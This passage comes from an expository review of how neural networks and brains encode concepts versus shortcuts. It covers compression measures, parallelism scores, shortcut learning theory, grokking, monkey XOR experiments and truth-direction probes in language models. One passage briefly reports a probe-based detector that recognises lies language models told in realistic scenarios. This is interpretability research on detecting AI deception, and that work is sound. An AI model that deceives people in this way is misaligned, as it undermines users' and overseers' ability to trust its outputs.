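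John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, quotes Chung as saying that simple representations are better early in learning and more detailed ones later. This goes beyond the theory, because $p$ counts the examples available to the readout and the formula doesn't describe how the network itself trains. The extension has some support. In a preprint with the same title as the journal article, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) followed a network through one pass over its training data. In the ReLU layers, dimension rose and $c$ fell, as the theory predicts for the best code. In the linear layers, both rose slightly.

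We can learn little about shortcuts from the theory, because it assumes that new inputs have the same statistics as the training examples. Wakhloo and colleagues leave other cases to future work.

### Comparing layers or comparing networks

The results may conflict because researchers compared different things. Chou and colleagues note that the tunnel-effect and neural-collapse studies mainly compared layers within one network, while their own study compared separately trained networks. Layers differ in many ways besides compression. In most of the networks that Ansuini and colleagues measured, dimension first rose with depth and then fell. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the network. If a probe for new classes works best on an earlier layer, an engineer should read from that layer, but the probe's result doesn't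 show which of two networks will transfer better.

However, this distinction doesn't fully explain the results. Ansuini and colleagues also compared the last hidden layers of separate networks, but they found that low dimension was the good sign. Their networks had different architectures, while Chou and colleagues compared networks within one architecture at a time, which may contribute to the difference in results. The two studies also defined success differently.

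### Familiar classes or new ones

The kind of new condition tested better explains why compression sometimes goes with success and sometimes with failure. Compression went with success when Ansuini and colleagues tested ordinary images of familiar classes, and also in the learning-rate study, which kept the same classes but broke their link with the cue. It went with failure in the tunnel-effect studies and in the work of Chou and colleagues, which tested new classes. The 2025 experiment on lazy and rich learning found both effects in the same networks. Richer training kept improving performance on corrupted images after it had begun to harm transfer to new classes, which makes it hard to attribute the conflict to differences between laboratories or measures.

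Galanti and colleagues found an exception, in which collapse carried over to new classes. The number of training classes may explain why. If classes collapse onto equally spaced points, they leave one fewer direction of variation than there are classes, so two classes leave one direction and 1,000 leave 999. A network that distinguishes 1,000 classes must keep many differences between objects, and some of these will probably help with a new class. But Chou and colleagues tested RegNets trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the more compressed versions still usually transferred worse. The results for pet breeds suggested that similarity between old and new classes also matters.

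### What the network discards

The effect of compression also depends on which information it removes. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) describes rich learning as favouring relevant features over irrelevant ones. It can place different tasks on separate low-dimensional manifolds at right angles to each other. This code is compressed but keeps the information each task needs.

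Wakhloo and colleagues saw a related change in recordings from eight rats learning to navigate a maze. Over the first four sessions, the total dimension of the activity fell, but the dimension of the part related to position and velocity rose. The researchers infer that the early compression removed activity unrelated to navigation. In later sessions, the total dimension rose again. Measuring only the total dimension would have missed the growth in information useful for navigation.

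Removing irrelevant variation can raise or lower the dimension. Suppose a layer encodes shape and size with a variance of 1 each and background brightness with a variance of 16. Its participation ratio is $18^2/258\approx1.26$, and removing the brightness signal raises it to 2. If the layer instead encodes shape, size and ten irrelevant properties with a variance of 1 each, removing the irrelevant properties lowers the ratio from 12 to 2. The layer ends up the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the direction of the change whether the network has discarded irrelevant or useful information.

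Collapse can help reveal a suspected shortcut if we measure it on images where the shortcut cue varies independently of the class. Suppose two networks classify squares and circles, and one encodes only shape while the other encodes only colour. On red squares and blue circles, both have a class separation of 1, because each class lands on a single point. On an even mix of all four combinations, the shape network still scores 1, but the colour network scores 0, because two squares now differ on average as much as any two images do. Collapse on the mixed images is good evidence that the activity no longer carries the cue, but this test again needs labelled blue squares and red circles.

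## What changes during training reveal

Most of the measurements so far describe a finished network. Developers usually also save copies during training, called checkpoints, which can show how a layer reached its final geometry. A concept and a shortcut that look alike at the end might have developed differently. The evidence suggests that checkpoints show a good deal about which properties are easy to learn, but much less about which will transfer.

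### Parallel directions can appear early and then fade

Yang and colleagues calculated how the parallelism score changes during training for a simple network with one hidden layer of linear units, which output plain weighted sums. The network trains on equal numbers of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, so colour can't serve as a shortcut for shape. As in the earlier example, the activity contains a shape signal and an interaction between shape and colour. If $\nu$ is the variance of the interaction divided by the variance of the shape signal ($g^2/a^2$ in the earlier notation), the score is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$.

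The inputs have such a ratio, $\nu_x$, and so do the targets, the answers the network learns to give. The targets' ratio, $\nu_y$, is zero if one output gives the shape and another gives the colour. It is above zero if the right answer depends on the combination of shape and colour, for instance if the network predicts prices and red squares cost more than the separate effects of being red and being square add up to.

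The strength $\lambda$ of either signal in the hidden layer grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,x\,y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the signal's strengths in the inputs and the targets, and $\gamma$ is large when the penalty on large output weights is small. While $\gamma\lambda$ is well below 1, the signal grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $xy$. Once $\gamma\lambda$ is well above 1, the network has mostly fitted that part of the targets, and $\lambda$ grows only with the square root of time. After long training $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{xy}$, so the final score is

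$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

When $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.04$, the inputs have a score of 0, the targets have a score of 0.92, and the network ends training at $(1-0.2)/(1+0.2)\approx0.67$. Whenever $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1, the score overshoots its final value during training. In the exponential phase, the shape signal's growth rate is 25 times the interaction's, so shape can grow a thousandfold while the interaction grows by about a third. The coding directions are then almost parallel. Later the shape signal's growth slows, the interaction catches up, and the score falls.

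The size of the overshoot depends on the initial weights. The values in the table are calculated from the exact solution of Yang and colleagues, with both signals starting equally strong. The starting value of $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.001 for small initial weights and 1 for large ones, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Training time | Score, small initial weights | Score, large initial weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
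| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Yang and colleagues prove that, if the score starts below its final value, smaller initial weights always produce a higher peak, and that the peak approaches 1 as those weights approach zero. The time the network spends near the peak also grows without bound.

An early checkpoint can therefore overstate how abstract the final network will be. At time 100, the network with small initial weights has a score of 0.99 and has removed about 92% of the loss that comes from shape, so it may look nearly finished. If squares and circles stay four standard deviations apart, the probe-transfer formula gives an error of about 2.4% at that score and 9% at the final one. A long plateau doesn't mean the score will hold, since the theory predicts one just before the score falls.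 Anyone who relies on a parallelism score should measure it on the weights they will use.

The fall happens because the network is learning the part of the targets that depends on the combination of shape and colour, which it needs to answer correctly. The fall is therefore not a sign that the network has turned to a shortcut.

### The effect of depth and of the units' response function

For a network with $L$ hidden layers, Yang and colleagues assume that all layers strengthen a signal by the same factor. The ratio in the last hidden layer then ends at

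$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

With $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.04$ as before, four hidden layers give $0.04^{0.8}\approx0.076$ and a score of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for one layer. Extra layers raise the score here because the targets have more parallel directions than the inputs. They would lower it if the inputs had more.

The four layers of this network would score 0.31, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86. A researcher who compared its first layer with the only hidden layer of the shallow network would wrongly conclude that the shallow network ends up more abstract.

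Linear networks always reach a score of 1 if the targets contain no interaction, as is usual when people label shape and colour separately. With ReLU units, such targets don't guarantee parallel directions when the inputs themselves mix the properties strongly. Yang and colleagues analysed very wide ReLU networks under some further assumptions, including that shape and colour are equally strong. When the targets contain no interaction, the score, measured just before the ReLU is applied, ends at 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. By their formula, it ends near 0 when $\nu_x$ is about 3.5 and approaches $-1$ as $\nu_x$ grows further.

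### Tests on image and language networks

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions about training on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated scenes. They selected red and blue cubes and spheres, and let the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls vary. In a small convolutional network, the score rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1. In small ResNets, the peak score was lower when the initial weights were larger. The final score was higher in networks with more blocks, from two to eight, and rose from layer to layer within the eight-block network.

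These results agree with the theory, although the networks were neither linear nor infinitely wide. The researchers had built a small interaction into the targets, so the experiments confirm that the score can peak and then fall when an interaction is present, but they do not show how often that happens with ordinary labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested two finished models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. These tests concern the result that a unit's response function weakens parallelism, and they don't track changes during training. The researchers replaced the non-linear function in one block with a linear one and measured the activity just after it. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers.

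The Gemma 4 experiment used 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242. A linear probe fitted to half of the pairs classified the words in the other half by language with 95.3% accuracy, up from 94.4%. This gain in accuracy is real but tiny. Each test set had 80 words, so it amounts to less than one extra correct word per direction. Accuracy fell for only one direction, French and Spanish, and by a single word.

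The same results also show that probes can transfer well when the score is low. The probes were already 94.4% accurate at a score of 0.207, probably because the score compared individual word pairs, and fitting a probe averages out the peculiarities of each pair.

Brain recordings give some support to the prediction about depth. Yang and colleagues reanalysed macaque responses to pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, grouping the pictures by whether the object is natural and whether it has limbs. Parallelism was much higher in IT, a late stage of the visual system, than in the earlier area V4. Probes for limbs transferred with 60% accuracy in IT and 37% in V4. However, each combination of the two properties contained only one category, so the change in activity from boats to tables includes every other difference between them as well as limbs.

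### How an easy cue gets ahead of a hard concept

None of these results shows whether a network learns a concept or a shortcut when both predict the label, because shape and colour were independent in the data. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network trained on data where both do. Its inputs are strings of $d$ digits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two digits, positive if they differ and negative if they match. The third digit equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining digits are random.

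They proved that, as $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third digit agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This holds at a point in training when, according to an earlier analysis, the same kind of network would have learned XOR if the third digit had been uninformative. The network therefore learns the cue first, and the cue delays its learning of XOR.

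The cue has an early advantage because the third digit predicts the label by itself, so any weight on it helps immediately. Neither of the first two digits predicts the label alone, so a unit gets a useful training signal from them only if it already weights them in roughly the right combination. Weights for the cue and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the constant push behind the cue is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the string length. For strings of 10,000 digits, that factor is about 100.

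In the next phase, the cue holds back the learning of XOR. A network adjusts its weights mostly in response to examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. Once the network can use the cue to classify the great majority of examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for the lost training signal. If the margin (how far the output lies on the correct side of zero) is $m$, the training signal from an ordinary example is scaled by about $e^{-m}$, which is under 1% at a margin of 5.

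The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on fresh examples at every step. It requires a wide layer, small initial weights, a small learning rate and large batches. The strictest assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, which makes exceptions very rare when strings are long. The proof also covers only a limited training time, so it doesn't establish what would happen if training continued indefinitely.

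With a constant share of exceptions, the outcome may be different. The cue stops growing when the margin reaches $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, because any further growth would cost more on the exceptions than it gains on the rest. XOR can then continue to grow. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that XOR overtakes the cue after a time

$$\tau = \frac{\ln\left(\sqrt{m^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,m^*}, \qquad m^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

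where $w_0$ is the initial size of the XOR weights and the clock starts when the cue has reached its balance. With $w_0=0.01$, this gives about 13 units of time if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are, and 404 if 0.1% are. These numbers aren't forecasts for real networks, but they show how strongly the delay depends on the share of exceptions.

In simulations with 100 digits, XOR overtook the cue when exceptions were common enough, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Different units carried the two features, and the units for the cue never disappeared. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks often contain both a concept and a shortcut. A network that relies on the cue after 300 steps may rely on it much less later, so an early checkpoint can overstate how much the trained network will depend on it. Finding a stored shortcut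 wouldn't show that a network relies on it, since the network that had learned XOR still contained the cue.

### Which feature the network learns first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the shortcut to come first. Let $q$ be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, $\beta_s$ the strength of the cue and $\beta_c$ the strength of the core feature. The network learns the cue faster at the start if

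$$\beta_s\,(2q-1) > \beta_c$$

At $q=95\%$, the cue has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, but at 75% it has to be twice as strong, and at 55% ten times. The growth law of Yang and colleagues has a similar form, since a signal's growth depends on the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. In both analyses, a network can learn a property that is prominent in the inputs faster than one that predicts the label better.

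Fazla and Hashemi's proof makes two main assumptions. One is a simple statistical model of the data, in which each input has a core part and a spurious part. The other is that training works in the neural tangent kernel regime, a mathematical approximation for very wide networks whose internal features barely change. This second assumption limits what the proof can explain about changing geometry. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the two strengths undefined, so nobody can check the condition for a new dataset before training on it. The result guarantees only that the cue dominates for some early period, without giving its length.

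During that period, the average output is on the correct side of the decision boundary for examples where the cue agrees with the label and on the wrong side for exceptions. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds behaved much as the theory predicts. When Fazla and Hashemi showed it the background and the bird separately, its output for the background levelled off much earlier than its output for the bird. They averaged these outputs over landbirds on land, where the bird and the background both point to the same label, so the curves show how quickly the network learned each one but not which would determine its answer if they conflicted.

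Examples that a network gets wrong early in training are likely to be exceptions to the shortcut, so an engineer can look for exceptions without knowing what the shortcut is. A bird may be hard to classify because of its background or because it is an unusual bird, and a single loss value doesn't distinguish these causes. To separate them, Fazla and Hashemi trained one network to rely more heavily on the shortcut by giving more weight to the examples it learned most easily. They froze it and trained a second network on what the first left unexplained, which gave each image separate difficulty scores for the shortcut and for the rest. They used these scores to choose 10% of the Waterbirds training images, and report that an ordinary network trained on this selection had 11.33% better worst-group accuracy.

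Yet early learning only suggests that a property is easy to learn, and the intended property can be easy too. In the example of red squares and blue circles, a network will probably learn colour first whether the engineer wants to sort by colour or by shape. Fazla and Hashemi's method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the concept. If the concept is easier, the first network would learn the concept, and the images that looked like exceptions to a shortcut might just be mislabelled or unclear.

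### Delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly, fails on held-out examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts to get them right. Researchers call this grokking. They usually study it in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 31 numbers, $20+15$ gives 4. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest, which are new combinations of familiar numbers.

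In 2022, Liu and colleagues looked for geometric signs of this change by measuring parallelograms among the embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for the numbers. The embeddings of 2, 5, 7 and 10 form a parallelogram if the step from 2 to 5 is the same as the step from 7 to 10. This is a stricter test than the parallelism score, because the steps must match in length as well as direction. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, describe a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues followed a different structure. The network in that study represented each number as an angle on a circle and added angles, at several frequencies. This circular code started to form before accuracy on held-out sums rose.

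In this case, monitoring the network's internal activity during training gave a warning that the test score did not. But the researchers could recognise the circular code only because modular addition has a known mathematical structure. Nobody has a comparable description of the internal structure a network should develop when it learns to recognise a waterbird.

Sager and colleagues asked whether networks that have learned the same method for addition are also organised the same way internally. Their networks had 256 units in the first hidden layer. To measure how many of these units mattered, they applied the participation ratio formula to the sizes of the units' outgoing weights. This gives an effective number of units, which is 256 if all units have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one unit has nonzero ones.

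After ordinary training, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 units were nearly unused. The researchers then changed the training rule so that every unit received a training signal of the same size. The effective number rose to 254. The network still used the circular code, and its test accuracy dropped only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

In the ordinary network, the computation became concentrated in fewer units during the delay, going from nearly all of them when the network first fitted its training data to about 60% by the time accuracy on held-out sums reached 95%. The altered network generalised without this change, so the concentration came from the training rule, not the concept. Someone who had watched only the ordinary network might have mistaken the concentration for a sign of a general solution.

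The two organisations differed in how well they could be reused. Sager and colleagues retrained each whole network on a new operation and counted the epochs (passes through the data) it took to reach 90% test accuracy.

| New operation | Concentrated start | Distributed start | No earlier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

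A concentrated network learned subtraction, which can use the same circular code, more than twice as fast as a distributed one. About two thirds of that advantage came from the nearly unused units. Removing them increased retraining time from 652 to 1,204 epochs, apparently because they had let the network build new combinations. Neither organisation had a consistent advantage on tasks that needed only a new readout of the existing sums, such as adding 7 to the answer.

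"Transfer" here means the speed of retraining, unlike its use for linear probes or unseen conditions. Both networks learned addition about equally well, and both were worse starting points for multiplication than random weights. So two networks can hold the same concept and still differ in how quickly they learn the next task.

The concentrated network was also more sensitive to the removal of units. Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss hurt accuracy most, and accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the concentrated network and 61 in the distributed one. A removal experiment that finds a few critical units may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the concept.

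Grokking also isn't quite a change from a shortcut to a concept, because a network that has memorised its training sums fails the ordinary test, which a network using a shortcut would pass.

### Two monkeys learn an XOR rule

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) studies similar learning in brains. Two monkeys watched a screen as a colour appeared and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and a blue diamond or a green square did not. This is again an XOR rule, but there is no cue like the third digit, because neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting with the first session. As the monkeys learned, they increasingly broke off the trials that would bring no reward.

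In the first of four learning stages, linear probes could read colour, shape and their XOR from the activity. By the last stage, colour, shape and the shape's width, which was never relevant to the task, had become harder to read, while the XOR remained as readable as before. Average accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into equal halves fell significantly, and the share of variance along the main direction rose from 47% to 58%. Single neurons initially responded to random mixtures of the properties but later responded mainly to the XOR.

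A probe for the XOR at a single point in training would have missed these changes. The XOR could already be decoded in the first stage, when the monkeys had barely begun to act on it, and it didn't become easier to decode later. Instead, the neural activity lost information about everything else. This is consistent with the objection that a concept can be present before anything depends on it.

Cross-condition accuracy for the XOR rose during learning. But Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues point out in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the prefrontal cortex*, an earlier preprint of the study, that the XOR also determines the reward, so the neurons may have been signalling an expected drink or a planned movement. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which pink and khaki followed the same rule as blue and green. They analysed activity after the colour appeared but before the shape, when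 the monkeys couldn't yet know whether a reward would come.

At this point the colour tells the animal only which shape would bring a reward. Over training, the brain came to use a shared axis for the old and new colours. In the first stage with the new colours, neurons that distinguished blue from green didn't distinguish pink from khaki in the same way, and the correlation between the two preferences was not significant ($-0.15$). By the last stage it was 0.37. A probe fitted to one pair of colours also transferred better to the other pair, although ordinary decoding hadn't improved.

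This is good evidence that learning can make coding directions parallel, because ordinary decoding stayed level while transfer rose. It is weaker evidence that an existing axis helps with new stimuli. The monkeys learned the new colours faster than they had learned the first pair, but the shared axis for colour appeared only after they had practised with the new ones. In the first stage, the XOR code transferred almost fully, but expected reward could explain that. The shape code transferred in part, but the shapes weren't new. The study also used only two animals, and the researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so the recordings from each stage came from different samples of neurons and can't show how any single neuron changed.

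When the new colours first appeared, many neurons mainly distinguished new from old. The activity then became a random mixture before it settled on the relevant property, so its dimension did not simply decline. Wojcik (2025) produced a similar sequence in a computer model that learns at two speeds. A fast external controller first creates a varied, loosely organised code, and slower changes to the connections then simplify it.

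If blue had led to a reward on 95% of trials regardless of shape, the same process might have produced neurons that responded mainly to colour. Dimension would still have fallen, and a colour code might well have carried over between squares and diamonds. The researchers could have distinguished that outcome from a learned XOR rule only by using the rare trials on which blue brought no reward.

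## Whether the tests hold in language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token. Researchers fit linear probes to its activity and name the resulting directions after the labels in the data, such as "truth" or "deception". But if all the true sentences in a probe's data share some other property, the probe may detect that property instead, as the earlier shape probe detected colour. Truth is a good test case because several groups have studied it with different controls.

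### Truth directions that transfer

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued early on for a truth direction. They gave LLaMA-2 models lists of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activity at the end of each statement. Each list covered one topic in one sentence form. In the larger models, true and false statements on a list formed separate clusters, and probes fitted to one list often worked on lists with other topics and forms. The researchers could also edit the activity to make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

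They considered whether a model might represent only how probable a text is, rather than whether it is true. For statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe that followed text probability would therefore do well on the original statements and badly on the negated ones.

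Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a failure of this kind, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*. A classifier built by Azaria and Mitchell told true from false statements accurately, but its training statements were all affirmative, and it failed on statements with the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that accompanies truth only in data like its training data. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a feature might be "close association", meaning that the city and the country belong together:

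| Statement | True | City and country belong together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

The first two rows correspond to the red squares and blue circles, and only the negated statements show which property a probe used.

Bürger and colleagues described the activity with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activity is then approximately

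$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic. This is the earlier worked example with truth in place of shape and negation in place of colour. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, and fitting both kinds together separates them.

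In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, the general direction reached an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. The direction also worked on German statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", which the researchers hadn't used to find it. Their detector was 94% accurate at recognising lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

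### Near-perfect probes that reverse

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine lists of statements. Three lists require only facts about cities: one contains single statements, one negated statements, and one pairs joined by "and". Three involve counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by two, five or six cities. The other three contain equations with one, two or three operations. They fitted each probe to 70% of a list, tested it on the rest, and then applied it to the other lists.

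Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to simple affirmative statements ranked held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

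High accuracy on the original list did not reveal the reversal because the 478 held-out statements were also all affirmative, so truth and association agreed in every one. An engineer using this test to choose a layer would have had no reason to avoid layer 7.

At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares imply a parallelism score of about $(0.10-0.38)/(0.10+0.38)\approx-0.58$ between affirmative and negated statements. At layer 12, each direction explained about 33%, which implies a score of 0. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern at layer 12 is a transitional stage in processing. They are probably right, because Marks and Tegmark saw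 a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues also say that early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. That can't be the whole explanation, because none of the statements used to fit these probes was negated. The probes must have used something whose relation to truth reverses under negation, such as close association.

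### Harder statements and different instructions

A truth direction that works on negated statements may still fail on other kinds. When statements involved counting two cities, a probe fitted to statements of that kind was nearly perfect, perhaps because the model could check each city without counting. The score for probes fitted and tested on the same kind of statement dropped with three cities and was 0.82 with five. A probe fitted to two-city statements scored only 0.57 on five-city statements. Probes fitted to equations with one operation also did much worse on equations with two or three.

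Poulis and colleagues treat difficulty as a limit on truth directions, and the effect appears in all four models. But they didn't check whether the models could classify these statements correctly. If a model can't distinguish right counts from wrong ones, it has no reliable judgement for a probe to find, and a score of 0.82 is well short of reliable. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so sentence length could explain part of the drop.

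At layer 25, a probe fitted only to one-operation equations scored an average of 0.96 on the three factual lists, which supports a broader truth direction. Equations and sentences about cities share few surface features, so text-specific cues probably do not explain the score.

The text around a statement also affects the probe directions. The researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the factual lists, probes trained on these prompts had directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained on plain statements, and at some layers the plain-statement probes did much worse on activity from the prompts. The directions barely changed when the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:". Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also shifted the directions, though less. The full effect seems to need both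 the instruction to judge the statement and the answer cue.

The failed transfer is better evidence here than the angles. Each factual probe had about 1,100 examples in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so many different directions could have fitted the data equally well.

### Geometry when a model infers a rule

A direction can transfer between sentences without influencing what the model does. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* compares geometry with behaviour in a text version of the task Bernardi and colleagues gave monkeys. On each trial, the model reads one of four invented words, such as "baf", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reverse without warning.

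As with the monkeys, the study tested inference using words the model had not yet seen since the reversal. It counted a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on the first such word after the trial that revealed the reversal. Open Llama and Qwen models met this criterion in only 16.2% of sessions before further training.

The rule in force, the response and the reward each have two values, which gives eight conditions. The researchers ran the cross-condition test from the monkey study on all 35 ways of halving them. In sessions with inference, cross-condition accuracy for the rule was 9 percentage points higher and its parallelism score was 0.08 higher. A second analysis tested whether a probe for the rule fitted on two words worked on the other two:

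| Measured after the word appears | Without inference | With inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word, ordinary decoding | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Word, transfer to the other rule | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Rule, ordinary decoding | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| Rule, transfer to other words | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Rule, parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The models coded the rule differently across sessions, with the largest difference in the higher layers. They coded the words in almost the same way across sessions.

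Just before each word appeared, however, cross-condition accuracy for the rule was already about 90% in sessions without inference, compared with about 93% in the others. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model will apply the rule to a new word. The two figures may be close partly because most trials come well after a reversal, when the text contains plenty of evidence about the current rule, whereas the test of inference concerns the first few trials. The held-out conditions also came from the same stretches of text as the others, so a probe might have detected a particular stretch instead of the rule.

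Model size may also account for some of the geometric difference. Larger models inferred the reversal more often, and the rule was easier to decode from them. The statistical test shuffled sessions without matching them by model, so it did not rule this out.

The study's training experiments avoid this problem by comparing models before and after a change. Training on new examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score for the rule from 0.48 to 0.64. When the researchers trained models only to make the coding directions parallel, and not to predict answers, the share rose to 43.2%. Applying this training to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first new word by about 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers had no clear effect.

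This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the geometry and the behaviour changed too. But the training used each trial's true rule to decide which directions to align, so it may have helped by teaching the models to tell the two rules apart, whether or not the directions became parallel. Training with the same labels but no reward for parallel directions would separate these explanations.

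### Correct answers and preferred answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that directions named after correctness or safety actually follow the model's own distribution over answers. An answer's "basin" is the set of all continuations that lead to it, and its mass $m(a)$ is their total probability. If $h(a)$ is the average activity at the end of answer $a$, the hypothesis is that one direction $w$ satisfies

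$$\log\frac{m(a)}{m(b)}\;\,w\cdot\big(h(a)-h(b)\big) > 0$$

for any two answers with different masses. In other words, $w$ ranks the answers by how probable the model finds them. Before the model answers, another direction should follow how concentrated the distribution is, measured by $\sum_a m(a)^2$. This is 0.66 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but only 0.34 for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. On new questions, probes for this quantity had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.75 with its estimated value.

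To separate correctness from answer probability, Yu and colleagues fitted separate probes to two sets of answer pairs. Each pair had one correct answer, labelled positive, and one wrong answer. In the first set, the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and in the second it gave the wrong answer a much higher probability. On the same new questions, probes fitted to the first set did better than picking the answer with the most probable text, while probes fitted to the second set did worse. This happened with all four Qwen and Gemma models on tests of science, social bias and safety.

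They then fitted probes to pairs of wrong answers, labelling the one that the model preferred. These probes had never received a correct answer as an example, yet they chose correct answers on new science questions nearly as often as probes fitted to pairs of any kind with a large difference in probability:

| Model | Most probable text | Probe, wrong answers only | Probe, any answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
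| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |

The effect also appeared when the researchers changed the activity of one model, Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference in activity between correct and wrong answers and added this direction while the model scored the options. Adding it favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong.

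These results are good evidence that a probe's labels don't determine what its direction tracks, but they don't show that the models lack a representation of truth. When a model prefers a wrong answer, it may represent that answer as true. A probe that read that representation perfectly would rank the wrong answer higher, and training it with the opposite labels would reverse the ranking. The experiment distinguishes the model's preference from actual correctness, but a probe that tracks the preference could still be tracking what the model represents as true.

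The reversal is also weaker on arithmetic word problems that the model solves step by step. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe fitted to preferred correct answers chose a correct solution for 78.7% of questions, and the probe fitted to the opposite pairs did so for 70.7%. With Gemma-3-4B, both probes beat the baseline. The gap between the probes may be small partly because nearly all the sampled solutions to some questions were right, and any probe does well on those.

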